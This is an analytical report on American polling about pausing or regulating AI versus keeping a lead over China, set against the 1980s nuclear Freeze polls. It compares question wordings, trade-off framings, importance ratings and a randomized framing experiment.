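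A September 2026 poll comes closer to asking about unilateral restraint. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reported that Data for Progress surveyed more than 1,300 likely voters and that more than two-thirds agreed with a proposal by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to ban superintelligent AI and halt other advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had set safety rules. As Common Dreams describes the bill, the halt would end when American rules were ready, regardless of what China was doing.

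That is about three times the support that Gallup found for a unilateral nuclear freeze in 1983. The most obvious explanation is that voters weren't thinking about China when they answered. The word "unilateral" strongly implies that the other side will carry on, whereas a description of a bill in Congress does not. Or Americans may see more benefit in acting alone on AI than on nuclear weapons. An extra missile matters mainly in comparison with the other side's missiles, so stopping alone seems to bring all of the risk and little of the gain. But someone who fears that an American company will lose control of its own system can expect an American law to reduce that danger even if Chinese companies go on. The polls can't separate these explanations, but if the first is right, a reminder about China could greatly reduce support for the bill.

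Polls on a joint pause are harder to find than polls on a pause in general. None of the three results above has a matching figure for a pause that China would also observe, so there is no AI equivalent of Gallup's comparison of bilateral and unilateral freezes. A 2018 survey asked Americans about cooperating with China on AI, but cooperation can mean much less than a binding halt.

Campaigners have noticed that the two policies differ. PauseAI, which lobbies for a halt to the training of more powerful AI systems, cites polls in which 64 to 69 percent of Americans support a pause. It also says that nobody can expect countries to risk their competitive advantage by pausing for long while others continue, so it calls for a global treaty. The group is therefore using polls about a pause in general to support a more specific policy. These polls may understate support for a treaty if some respondents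 opposed a pause because they assumed that China would race ahead.

They could also overstate it. With 67 percent already in favour of a pause, a clause binding China can win over at most the remaining third, and it may put off some people who had said yes, because mentioning China will make some respondents wonder whether it would keep its word. The Freeze polls had less of this problem because the baseline question already named the Soviet Union. In an AI poll, the clause both reassures respondents about China and reminds them of it, and only an experiment with random assignment could show which effect is larger.

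Calling the AI treaty "verified" would repeat the difficulty with the Freeze, because respondents would be asked to assume both the deal and the means of checking it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a group of countries in limiting the size of AI training runs and restricting dangerous research. Verification is a key part of the plan because the two countries don't trust each other. The 350 foreign policy experts whom the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) surveyed about the period up to 2035 were not optimistic about getting that far. They thought a deal between Washington and Beijing was the most likely route to a binding agreement on AI, but CFR calls this a dim prospect.

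Pollsters could describe the checks in a treaty without saying whether the rival would comply. They might say that each country could inspect the other's largest data centres, and that experts disagree about how much computing power either could hide. Respondents would then judge for themselves whether such a treaty was good enough. Pollsters could later ask whether respondents expected China to comply, and compare support among those who did and those who did not. Gallup asked both kinds of question in 1983, about the freeze and about Soviet inspections, but the published results give only the totals for each.

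## Asking Americans to choose between AI safety and staying ahead of China

*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national Quinnipiac University Poll of adults, found in September 2026 that 86 percent of Americans supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed AI development, while 9 percent opposed it. These figures are the closest thing to a baseline for questions that set AI safety against the race with China. Quinnipiac mentioned slower development in its question but did not add that another country would gain from it.

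Other pollsters got similar results without mentioning a rival. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall) reports a 2025 Gallup survey for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group concerned with American competitiveness in technology. Eighty percent of adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9 percent wanted the fastest possible development even if it meant fewer rules. *Trump and AI* (2026), an online poll of 1,007 likely voters in mid-September, asked people what they prioritised most in AI, and 76 percent chose safety while 12 percent chose innovation.

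The baseline depends on the policy, though. The day before Quinnipiac published its 86 percent figure, the Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) reported that 71 percent of Americans prefer candidates who support stricter AI guardrails. The lower figure is unsurprising, because choosing a candidate is a bigger commitment than approving of a standard. But support in a trade-off question could also be 15 points below the 86 percent for reasons unrelated to China.

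### Questions that bring in the race

In December 2025, pollsters for Fox News (2025) asked registered voters whether the top priority of American AI policy should be "rapid advancement to maintain a global lead ahead of China and other nations" or "careful development to address potential risks and effects within the United States". Voters chose careful development by 80 to 19 percent. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that a Democratic and a Republican firm jointly surveyed 1,001 people by telephone and online, with a margin of error of 3 points. Majorities in every group chose caution, but Republicans, men and voters aged 65 and over were more likely than others to choose speed.

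The AI Policy Institute, a nonprofit that advocates caution in AI development, asked 1,007 likely voters a milder version of this question in June 2026 (*AI Toplines*, 2026). Respondents read that some leaders wanted the government to help American companies "innovate quickly and stay ahead of foreign competitors", while some officials feared national security risks from releasing the most advanced models without review. They then chose whether the government should focus on AI opportunity, with no new review requirements, or on safety review. Respondents preferred safety review by 69 to 19 percent, including 74 percent of Democrats and 62 percent of Republicans.

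The institute named China in a different question, about developing shared safety standards with other countries. Respondents read arguments from both sides, including a warning from opponents that American progress would slow "while adversaries like China continue developing AI without restrictions". Fifty-five percent supported the standards and 26 percent opposed them. Democrats supported them by 55 to 28 percent and Republicans by 49 to 33.

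Narrative Strategies (2026), a communications firm, surveyed 1,033 registered voters online that same month. Given two statements about what the United States needs to do, 68 percent chose "move carefully on AI so we can understand and manage its risks" and 25 percent chose "move quickly on AI so we can lead the world and secure its benefits". Democrats preferred moving carefully by 73 to 19 percent, and Republicans by 62 to 33.

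A Change Research poll of 2,702 registered voters in April 2026 asked more directly about losing the American lead. In *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, Swartz, the firm's head of product, reports that a majority preferred stricter rules even if these might give up the lead to China. Republicans were less keen than Democrats or independents, but more of them supported regulation than opposed it. Swartz gives neither the exact wording nor the percentages, so the size of the majority is unclear. He cites the firm's February poll of 1,741 voters only for their general mood. Among those who expected AI to change their lives within five years, more thought the change would be bad than good.

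The Politico Poll of September 2026 produced the closest result. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that 63 percent of respondents said there was a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but they were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind to reduce that risk. Many, especially Trump voters, also prioritized keeping a lead over other countries, including China.

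The table sets these questions beside the Quinnipiac baseline.

| Poll | Restraint offered | Rival mentioned | Loss of the American lead | For restraint | For the other side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll, Sept. 2026 | Independent safety standards | None | Not mentioned | 86% | 9% |
| Fox News, Dec. 2025 | Careful development | China and other nations | Implied | 80% | 19% |
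| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Government safety review | Foreign competitors | Implied | 69% | 19% |
| Narrative Strategies, June 2026 | Moving carefully | None by name ("lead the world") | Implied | 68% | 25% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Safety standards shared with other countries | China | Suggested by opponents | 55% | 26% |
| Change Research, April 2026 | Stricter rules | China | Possible | Majority | Minority |
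| Politico Poll, Sept. 2026 | Slowing down | Other countries | Possible | Split | Split |

### Why the answers differ

None of these pollsters told respondents that the United States would definitely lose its lead. Fox's careful option contains no forecast about China, so a voter could choose it and still expect the United States to stay ahead. Change Research and Politico came closer, but they used the word "potentially", so respondents had to judge the odds themselves. Someone who thinks there is a one in ten chance of falling behind could accept that risk in exchange for stricter rules, but might reject the same rules if China were certain to take the lead. In 1982, by contrast, respondents had to assume that a nuclear freeze would give the Soviets an advantage.

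Politico's respondents split, while Change Research found a majority for restraint. Uncertainty about the loss can't explain the difference, since both pollsters described the loss as possible. The type of restraint is a better explanation. Companies might follow stricter rules and still develop AI faster than their Chinese competitors, for example if the rules only require tests that take a few weeks. Slowing down seems more likely to make them fall behind, because it directly reduces their speed.

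*The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that 48 percent of the more than 2,000 adults in Politico's poll agreed that AI was now advanced enough to pause development outright. The alternative was that the country should continue building powerful AI because of its potential benefits. Since support for a pause was below half even against this alternative, competition with China can't explain the whole split over slowing down.

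But other pollsters have found far more support for slowing AI. In the same month as the Politico Poll, Quinnipiac gave Americans four options for what U.S. AI companies should do. Thirty percent said they should stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated, and 47 percent said they should slow down, for a total of 77 percent. In a 2025 Verasight poll, 67 percent supported a temporary pause, also well above Politico's 48 percent. Part of the reason may be that Verasight described a pause until regulation was stronger, which sounds easier to end than an outright pause.

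Naming China does not seem to matter much by itself. Fox named it and found 80 percent support for caution, while Narrative Strategies mentioned only leading the world and found 68 percent. If the name alone made people less supportive of restraint, Fox's figure should be the lower one. One reason Fox's figure is so high is that its pollsters recorded only 1 percent as "don't know", whereas 12 percent chose "not sure" on the AI Policy Institute's question about foreign competitors. Among people who picked a side, support for restraint was 81 percent in the Fox poll, 78 percent in the institute's and 73 percent in the Narrative Strategies poll, so the gap between Fox and the institute shrinks from 11 points to 3.

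The institute's poll allows a better test because the same people also answered a similar question that didn't mention foreign competitors. In that question, the argument against a formal safety review was that too much regulation could create red tape and slow American innovation. Respondents favored the review by 68 to 20 percent, nearly the same as the 69 to 19 percent when the question mentioned staying ahead of foreign competitors. The two questions also differed in other ways. The one that mentioned competitors listed dangers the review would look for, such as cyberattacks and bioweapons, while the other compared the review to the process for new drugs. The list of dangers may have won back some people put off by the mention of competitors. Even so, the two results don't suggest that a passing reference to foreign competition greatly reduces support for restraint.

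Giving people a reason to go faster seems to matter more than whether that reason involves a rival. Gallup's fast option meant fewer rules for safety and data security and offered no benefit beyond speed itself, and only 9 percent chose it. Between 19 and 25 percent chose the fast option in the Fox, AI Policy Institute and Narrative Strategies polls, which gave a purpose for going fast. The institute's warning about red tape and slower innovation drew as much support for going fast as its mention of foreign competitors. People can also accept that regulation may harm innovation and still support it. The Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland surveyed 1,202 adults in the summer of 2025 and found them receptive to that argument, but majorities in both parties favoured all five proposals for regulating AI that the survey described.

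Pollsters can strengthen the case for restraint in the same way, by presenting it as protection against foreign enemies. An older AI Policy Institute poll, from June 2024, offered 1,040 Americans "a careful controlled approach" that would prevent the release of tools that terrorists and foreign adversaries could use against the United States. The alternative was to move "as fast as possible to be the first country to get extremely powerful AI". TIME reported that 75 percent of Democrats and 75 percent of Republicans preferred the careful approach. Those voters were sceptical of racing, but someone worried mainly about China could also have picked the careful option, because it kept dangerous tools away from adversaries.

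When the institute named China in that poll, it also changed the restraint it asked about. Fifty percent thought the United States should use its advantage to stop any country from building a powerful AI system, by enforcing safety restrictions and testing requirements. Twenty-three percent preferred to build as fast as possible and gain a decisive advantage over Beijing. Support could have fallen from 75 to 50 percent because the question named China, or because respondents had doubts about policing AI research in the rest of the world. The poll is also more than two years old, and AI has become far more capable since.

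### What a third option does to the answers

Most of the trade-off questions offered two positions and, at most, a "not sure" option. Many Americans want both safety and a lead in AI. In the Gallup survey, 79 percent thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, and 80 percent wanted to keep the safety rules even if development slowed, so at least 59 percent held both views. On a two-sided question, these people have to give up one aim, or decide that the two don't really conflict and pick the option that sounds more sensible. The "careful" option has an advantage there, since few people want a powerful technology developed carelessly.

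The June 2026 AI Policy Institute poll shows how much support for an AI ban depends on the alternative offered. It described a temporary ban on building AI systems more powerful than today's until research had proved them safe. Respondents preferred the ban to no regulation by 63 to 17 percent, but they preferred mandatory safety measures to nearly the same ban by 66 to 21 percent. Support for the ban was 42 points lower in the second comparison, even though the same people answered both questions and neither question mentioned China.

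That happens to equal the 42-point drop in support for the Freeze when the question gave the Soviets an advantage. Respondents in the 2026 poll abandoned a ban without learning anything worrying about it. They preferred mandatory safety measures, which the other question hadn't offered. Daniel Colson, the institute's director, told TIME in 2024 that voters saw stopping AI as unrealistic and giving companies free rein as risky, and wanted guardrails in between. His explanation fits the 2026 figures well, though his organisation also advocates that middle course.

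A poll on the race with China could include a similar compromise, such as mandatory safety testing along with more public money for American AI research. Some people on both sides would probably choose it. The poll would then be a poor measure of how many people would give up the lead for safety, because the compromise would let them avoid that choice, but it might still be a good guide to the policy they want.

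### The gap between the parties

Republicans were somewhat less favourable to restraint than Democrats on most of these questions, but the gap was about the same whether or not a rival was mentioned. When the AI Policy Institute asked about safety review and foreign competitors, 74 percent of Democrats and 62 percent of Republicans favoured restraint. On the question about red tape and American innovation, the figures were 76 and 64 percent, also a 12-point gap. Each party had around 350 respondents, so the difference between them has a margin of error of roughly 9 points after accounting for weighting, which is too large to rule out a modest change in the gap. In the Gallup survey, which named no rival in its trade-off, the parties were 9 points apart.

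Goddard's headline attributes the polarisation over AI rules to fears of China. The Politico Poll gives this some support, since Trump voters were keener on keeping the lead. But Landymore reports a similar divide on the pause question. Among Kamala Harris's 2024 voters, 58 percent wanted a pause and 28 percent wanted to continue for the sake of AI's benefits, compared with 44 and 40 percent of Trump voters. Trump voters were also less likely to see at least a moderate chance that AI would destroy humanity (60 percent, compared with 70 percent of Harris voters), which gives them less reason to slow down whatever China does.

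The two Change Research polls point more towards China as a cause. In March 2025 the firm asked 2,299 registered voters about stricter rules that made American companies less competitive globally, and Swartz reports majority support across party lines. For the April 2026 question, which named China, he says only that more Republicans wanted regulation than opposed it. Republican support may have fallen below half because the question named China. It may also have fallen during the year between the polls, when Trump and his advisers often argued that regulation would make the country lose its lead.

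Republican voters still support some restrictions when national security comes up. In the AI Policy Institute poll, 65 percent of them supported government testing of advanced models for national security risks, compared with 56 percent of Democrats. Export controls to keep American AI from China, Russia and other adversaries had the support of 72 percent of Republicans and 61 percent of Democrats. Testing is meant to find threats to the United States and export controls are meant to hold back its rivals, so voters can support both without risking the American lead.

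The *National Tracking Poll Topline Report* (2026) covers a May 2026 survey of 750 Republican voters, conducted for Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that favours AI safeguards. Seventy-one percent wanted the law to require independent security testing of the most advanced AI systems. When asked to choose between two members of Trump's circle, 71 percent sided with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who promised to keep things safe, and 12 percent with David Sacks, who wanted to "let the private sector cook".

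The same Republicans supported a deal with China by 77 to 9 percent. ARI described a deal in which Trump would force China to accept American rules on AI, and "America, not China" would set the global standard. Respondents could therefore back both limits on AI and American leadership, under a president most of them liked. The result does not show how many would accept a deal that treated the two countries as equals, or one from a Democratic president. But it suggests that Republicans who choose speed in a trade-off question may have little objection to limits if China has to follow them too.

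### How the drop compares with the Freeze

Measured from Quinnipiac's 86 percent, mentioning the race appears to lower support by 6 points in Fox's question, 17 points in the AI Policy Institute's question about foreign competitors, and 31 points in the institute's question about shared standards. The drop to Politico's split would be larger still. Someone could therefore use the Fox poll to argue that China hardly matters to Americans, or the Politico poll to argue the opposite.

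Those subtractions can't isolate the effect of the race, because the pollsters interviewed different groups at different times and, more importantly, asked about different policies. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) compares eight questions on federal oversight from its June poll, and support ranges from 59 to 78 percent. Neither the highest nor the lowest figure came from a question that mentioned a rival. So ordinary differences in wording can move support by 19 points within one survey.

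A better parallel to the Freeze polls comes from May 2024, when a pollster asked the same question twice. McLaughlin & Associates surveyed 2,000 registered voters online for America's New Majority Project (2024), in partnership with former Republican House Speaker Newt Gingrich's company, Gingrich360. It asked whether they preferred policies that let Americans develop AI "as quickly as possible" or policies that "put limits on its development". The first time, 66 percent wanted limits and 19 percent wanted the fastest development. Support for limits was almost equal among Republicans (66 percent) and Democrats (64 percent).

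The pollster then raised the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI and repeated the question. Support for limits fell to 50 percent, and support for the fastest development rose to 33 percent. The respondents and the policy were the same, and the change was far too large to be due to chance in a sample of that size.

Support for limits on AI fell 16 points after the warning, to half the public, while support for the Freeze fell 42 points, to 30 percent. About 24 percent of the original supporters of AI limits gave up on them, or slightly more if some people moved the other way. About 58 percent of the Freeze's original supporters gave up on it, assuming everyone answered both questions.

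The 1982 and 2024 questions differ too much to show that Americans worry less about China than they did about the Soviet Union. Voters in 2024 considered a threat that limits on AI might make more likely, whereas the 1982 question made the rival's advantage part of the policy. "Limits" was also much vaguer than the Freeze, so respondents could imagine limits too mild to affect the race. Support for limits would probably have been lower if the 2024 question had described limits on American companies that put China ahead.

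Other features of the 2024 poll could have made the drop larger than a single sentence about China would. America's New Majority Project also asked whether the Chinese Communist Party becoming the leader in AI was a greater risk to safety than rapid development in the United States, and whether respondents trusted the party to comply with international limits. If those questions came between the original question and its repeat, as their order in the published summary suggests, respondents had thought about Chinese dominance and cheating before they answered again. Asking the same people a question twice can also shift their answers in either direction.

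Many people wanted limits on AI despite their worries about China. Seventy-four percent did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with an agreement, so at least 24 percent of the sample distrusted it but still preferred limits at the end. Forty-three percent considered Chinese leadership in AI a greater danger than rapid American development, while 33 percent wanted American AI to advance as quickly as possible.

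## How the race with China ranks among other aims

Trade-off questions make people give something up. In rating questions, people instead judge how important each aim is by itself, often on a scale from "not at all" to "extremely" important. A person can therefore rate both AI safety and American leadership extremely important without saying which she would sacrifice, so a single high rating means little until we know how the same people rated other aims.

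### Human control comes first

In September 2026, the Associated Press and NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago, asked Americans to rate the importance of several aims for the government's approach to AI. They interviewed 2,140 adults, with a margin of error of 2.9 points (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that about 8 in 10 called it extremely or very important to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Most people also gave high ratings to limiting environmental harm and growing the economy. About half rated promoting innovation highly, and slightly fewer gave competing with China a high rating.

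Democrats and Republicans gave similar ratings to human control, innovation and protecting workers. Republicans rated competition with China higher than Democrats did, while Democrats cared more about the environment.

In the same survey, 64 percent said AI was developing too fast, 27 percent said the pace was about right and 8 percent said it was too slow. Seventy-six percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans chose "too fast". Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) gives almost the same overall figure, 63 percent, from a February survey.

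Respondents can say AI is moving too fast, as they can give a rating, without accepting any trade-off. Someone who says so can still oppose a law that slows only American companies. Others reject the argument about China altogether. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, told the Associated Press that she didn't understand the reasoning "they're doing it, so we have to do it".

A survey from March 2026 produced a similar order. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026), an article for the news site Semafor, reports that AI guardrails and copyright protection had more support than the view that it is important for America to lead China in technology. The Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative organisations, commissioned the survey. The coalition represents actors, musicians and writers whose work AI threatens, so it has a direct stake in AI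 rules, especially on copyright.

The sponsor's interest is a reason to look closely at the wording, since few people would object to "guardrails". But the ranking is believable, because the Associated Press and NORC have no such stake and also found that competition with China ranked well below human control. The headline is easier to misread, because support for guardrails can be higher than support for a lead over China even if many people want both and might choose the lead if they had to pick one. The article's text also gives no percentages, so the difference could be small.

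### How a majority can call leadership crucial

A spring 2025 survey of 2,000 adults by the nonprofit research institute RAND seems to have found a more competitive public. In *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), RAND asked whether Americans shared the Trump administration's view of AI as a contest the country must win, and called the answer "a resounding yes".

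Respondents rated the importance of American world leadership in AI from 0 (unimportant) to 10 (critical to the national interest). Thirty-seven percent gave it a 10, and 72 percent gave it at least a 6.

Whether a majority considers leadership "crucial" depends on which scores count. Only a score of 10 was labeled "critical", and well under half of respondents chose it. Including 9s brings the total to 44 percent, and including 8s as well brings it to 56 percent. The 72 percent also includes people who answered barely above the midpoint.

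In June 2026, Pew Research Center asked 3,488 adults how important it was for the United States to be the world's leader in developing AI, offering answers in words instead of numbers. Its *Topline questionnaire* (2026) reports that 22 percent said extremely important, 21 percent very, 34 percent somewhat, 13 percent not too and 9 percent not at all. Pew emphasised the 43 percent who chose one of the top two answers, though 77 percent considered leadership at least somewhat important.

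| Survey | Strictest count | Middle count | Broadest count |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, spring 2025 | 37% (score of 10) | 44% (9 or 10) | 72% (6 or more) |
| Pew Research Center, June 2026 | 22% (extremely important) | 43% (extremely or very) | 77% (at least somewhat) |

A score of 9 isn't the same as "very important", so the columns are only roughly comparable. Even so, the two surveys may reflect much the same opinion, described differently. The Associated Press and NORC's figure for competing with China, slightly under half, is also close to the middle counts.

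RAND's headline is therefore compatible with the low rank of competition with China in the 2026 survey. A large majority can think American leadership matters, and just under half can rate it very highly, while 8 in 10 rate human control very highly. RAND reported no rating for safety or human control, so its figures can't show whether people cared more about leadership or about those aims.

The questions also differed in substance. RAND asked about being the world leader, while the Associated Press and NORC asked what the government should treat as important. Someone who wants America to lead may think companies can achieve that without the government's help.

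Opinion may also have changed in the year and a half between the surveys. Napolitan News Service (2026), which publishes polls by Scott Rasmussen, found that the share of registered voters who thought programs like ChatGPT were good for America fell from 48 percent in July 2025 to 39 percent in March 2026. The share who thought they were bad rose from 28 to 39 percent. People who have become more negative about AI have less reason to want their country to lead in it.

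### Rivalry with China or interest in the technology

People may want America to lead in AI because they fear China, or because they expect the leading country to get the best medicines and the most profitable companies. RAND tried to separate these motives by also asking how concerned people would be if China became the world leader. On that question, 38 percent gave a 10 and 72 percent gave at least a 6, almost the same as on the question about American leadership.

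RAND compared both answers with how familiar people said they were with AI applications such as ChatGPT and self-driving cars, adjusting for sex, education and age. People who reported more familiarity rated American leadership as more important, but they were not noticeably more worried about China leading. RAND concluded that many Americans want to lead in AI for the opportunities it offers, whereas their worry about China comes from a broader sense of competition with that country.

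That is plausible, but familiarity with AI is an indirect measure of motive. People who use AI a lot may also read more about it, and so hear more often that America must win the race. RAND also didn't adjust for party. A more direct test would ask randomly chosen groups how concerned they would be if China, Japan or Britain took the lead. If people mainly wanted the benefits of being first, losing to Britain should bother them nearly as much as losing to China.

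Democrats and Republicans rated innovation about equally in 2026, but Republicans put more weight on competing with China. This difference supports RAND's broader point that the two motives are distinct.

Americans also value leadership in science and technology generally. In a 2026 poll by Research!America, a group that campaigns for medical research, 54 percent called it very important and another 38 percent somewhat important. That total of 92 percent is 15 points higher than the share in Pew's survey who considered leadership in AI at least somewhat important. The two scales differ, so the exact gap means little, but some people who value leadership in science seem to value it less in AI.

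People can want the United States to lead in AI and still want it to work with allies. Vigers and Lall report that in Gallup's 2025 survey, 42 percent of Americans wanted the country to develop AI with a broad group of allies and friendly countries, 19 percent preferred a smaller group of close allies, and 14 percent wanted it to work independently.

### Who Americans think is ahead

Few Americans in Pew's June survey believed the premise behind warnings about losing the lead in AI, that the United States is ahead. Thirty-six percent said China was more advanced in developing AI and 12 percent said the United States was, according to Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026). Eighteen percent thought the two were about equal, and 33 percent weren't sure.

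Other pollsters got very different answers. Napolitan News Service's *Mixed Views on Strength of U.S. Versus China* (2026) reports that in May, 33 percent of 1,000 registered voters said China led the world in AI research and development and 32 percent said the United States did. Seventeen percent called the countries equal and 18 percent weren't sure. In a 15-country poll by the British firm Public First, 51 percent of Americans thought the United States was leading and 24 percent thought China was, according to Wilkins's *Consensus Grows That China Is Crushing the United States at AI*.

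The remaining 25 percent in the Public First poll answered "don't know", so the firm apparently didn't let people say that the countries were equal. The lack of that option can explain only part of the difference, because even if everyone who chose "equal" in Pew's survey had picked the United States instead, the US share would have reached just 30 percent. Napolitan's sample of voters may also differ from Pew's sample of all adults. Napolitan's poll also asked about the economy and the military, and more people thought America was ahead in those areas. If those questions came first, they may have made respondents more confident.

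Because so many people are unsure, small differences in the questions could greatly change how the others answer. Many Americans have probably never had a reason to compare U.S. and Chinese AI systems.

Beliefs about which country is ahead affect how people understand a gain clause. Someone who thinks America is ahead would read "China would take the lead" as describing a change, while someone who thinks China already leads, as many Americans thought the Soviets did in nuclear arms in 1982, would read it as describing the present. The second person could dismiss the warning because they think the race is already lost, or take it more seriously because they think restraint would put America even further behind.

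Pew's results provide little evidence that believing China is ahead makes people more eager to catch up. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to say China was ahead (43 versus 30 percent), but less likely to call American leadership extremely or very important (34 versus 54 percent). Women differed from men in the same way. However, these are averages for whole groups, and party loyalty could explain both answers. Republicans may credit an administration they support with American progress and also share its determination to win.

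### From a rating to a choice

Suppose that 80 percent of respondents rate human control highly and 47 percent rate competing with China highly, which is close to what the Associated Press and NORC found. Suppose also that people who rate only one aim highly would choose it over the other. The number who would choose human control then depends on how many people rate both aims highly, which can't be determined from the totals.

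Human control is rated highly by 80 percent and competition by 47 percent. These shares add up to 127 percent, so at least 27 percent must rate both highly. If exactly 27 percent do, then 53 percent rate only human control highly and 20 percent rate only competition highly. Human control is then sure to win a forced choice, with between 53 and 80 percent.

But as many as 47 percent of respondents could rate both aims highly. In that case, 33 percent rate only human control highly and 20 percent rate neither aim highly. Only the 33 percent would be sure to choose human control over the other aim. The remaining 67 percent could choose either, so the share choosing human control could be anywhere from 33 to 100 percent.

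The same ratings are thus consistent with an overwhelming majority for human control and with a two-to-one majority against it. They are also consistent with both the majority for stricter rules that Swartz reports and the Politico Poll's split over slowing down. Pollsters could narrow the range of possible results by publishing how many people rated both aims highly, but they would still need to ask those people to choose. Their answers would depend on how much of each aim was at stake. Someone who rates both highly might accept a month's delay for safety tests but refuse a five-year halt.

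In Gallup's 2025 survey, 79 percent of respondents called an American lead in AI important, and 9 percent chose speed over safety rules. Even if all of the 9 percent also wanted that lead, nearly nine in ten people who did either preferred to keep the rules or weren't sure.

The choice Gallup offered did not mention a gain for another country. Napolitan News Service mentioned one in March 2026, when it asked registered voters which was the bigger risk. Forty-three percent chose letting companies develop AI with limited regulation, and 33 percent chose strict regulation that might allow countries like China to become the world leader. The result was much closer than Gallup's, but Napolitan asked voters to compare risks rather than choose a policy.

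Ratings seem to be a better guide to which groups are more likely to favour speed than to how many people will favour it. In Pew's survey, 54 percent of Republicans, 50 percent of men and 56 percent of people aged 65 and over called American leadership extremely or very important. RAND had also found higher ratings among men and older people. All three groups were more likely than others to choose speed in the Fox News poll, although most of their members chose caution.

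Trust in AI may also help explain who favours speed. In Gallup's survey, 56 percent of those who wanted the fastest possible development trusted AI at least somewhat, compared with 30 percent of those who wanted to keep the safety rules.

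## Experiments that assign race messages at random

None of the AI polls described so far gave different messages to randomly chosen groups. Zhang and Dafoe did this in 2018 with 2,000 American adults to test whether arguments about an AI arms race would change people's views on military AI and on cooperation with China (*AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, 2019).

### One prompt and three articles

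Everyone in the experiment first read that, according to leading analysts, an "AI arms race" was beginning, and that the United States and China were investing billions of dollars in AI for surveillance, autonomous weapons, cyber operations and other uses. About a quarter of respondents, the control group, read nothing else. The rest also read one of three short articles, which *Appendix B* to the report prints in full.

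In the nationalist article, military and technology leaders called for much more government spending on AI to keep the United States ahead of China. The article included a leaked memo in which a security official compared China's effort to the Manhattan Project and said China was "on a path to getting there first".

The risk article warned that the race itself was dangerous, because both countries might try to stay ahead by deploying military AI that they didn't fully understand, and an accident could escalate into the use of nuclear weapons. It ended with Elon Musk's warning that competition over AI was the most likely cause of a third world war. The common humanity article had the same paragraph about accidents but ended with the physicist Stephen Hawking, who warned that AI could be the worst event in the history of civilisation but also thought that researchers could use it for the good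 of the world.

Respondents then rated two statements, in random order. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, "even if doing so may exacerbate the arms race". The other was that it should work hard to cooperate with China to avoid the dangers of a race, even if that meant giving up some American advantages. Cooperation could include joint research or common safety standards. Answers ran from −2 (strongly disagree) through 0 (neither agree nor disagree) to +2 (strongly agree).

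| Article | People | More military AI: agree / disagree | Average score | Cooperation: agree / disagree | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 510 | 49% / 14% | 0.62 | 49% / 16% | 0.55 |
| Nationalist | 505 | 48% / 17% | 0.54 | 46% / 19% | 0.44 |
| Risk | 493 | 46% / 20% | 0.43 | 50% / 16% | 0.61 |
| Common humanity | 492 | 50% / 13% | 0.61 | 51% / 15% | 0.60 |

The average scores leave out people who answered "I don't know", who made up between 12 and 16 percent of each group.

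The statement about cooperation comes closer to restraint, because common safety standards would limit both countries. It also includes a mild gain clause, since the United States would have to give something up. Even so, about three times as many people in the control group agreed with it as disagreed. But agreeing with it is not the same as supporting a pause or safety rules that delay AI.

### Why the nationalist article changed so little

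The nationalist article did not increase support for spending more on military AI, which was 48 percent among those who read it and 49 percent in the control group. Support for cooperation was 3 points lower among readers, but with about 500 people in each group, that difference has a margin of error of about 6 points. The article could therefore have lowered support for cooperation by as much as about 9 points or raised it by as much as about 3.

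The control group had already seen much of what was in the article. They had read about the race in the prompt and about falling behind China in the statement on military AI. The experiment therefore measures how much an argument for winning the race adds once people know there is one. If the prompt made people less willing to cooperate, it did so in all four groups, so comparing them can't reveal that effect. To measure it, Zhang and Dafoe would have needed another group that read nothing about a race and a policy question that didn't mention China.

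The same survey included one experiment that varied only the country's name. Half the sample rated American AI research and development against that of other industrialised countries, and the other half rated China's. Forty-six percent called the American work above average or the best in the world, compared with 53 percent for the Chinese work. The difference in average ratings was small but unlikely to be due to chance. About a quarter of respondents said they didn't know. So even in 2018, many people who read the nationalist article's call to stay ahead in the AI race didn't think the United States was winning it.

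### What fell by 27 percent

Zhang and Dafoe report that only the risk article had a clear effect. It reduced agreement with more military investment by 3 points, from 49 percent to 46 percent. They describe this as a 27 percent reduction, which could be misread as a fall of 27 points or a fall from 49 percent to about 36 percent.

The 27 percent seems to describe the fall in the average score. In the table, that score falls from 0.62 to 0.43, a drop of 31 percent. Counting everyone who answered "I don't know" as an average respondent, instead of leaving them out, makes the drop 27 percent, so Zhang and Dafoe probably did this. Either way, the score moved by less than a fifth of a point on a scale that spans four points. A percentage makes little sense on this scale because zero is only the midpoint. If the control group had averaged 0.2, the same shift would have been a fall of nearly 100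 percent.

However, the 3-point drop in agreement understates the change. The share who strongly agreed was 5 points lower than in the control group, and the share who disagreed was 6 points higher. Some readers may have become less enthusiastic without changing sides.

*Appendix C* gives standard errors, a measure of uncertainty due to chance, for several experiments in the survey but not for the effects of these articles. A rough calculation from the published answers gives a margin of error of 0.16 points for the drop, so the true drop could be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.35 points, or 6 to 56 percent of the control group's score.

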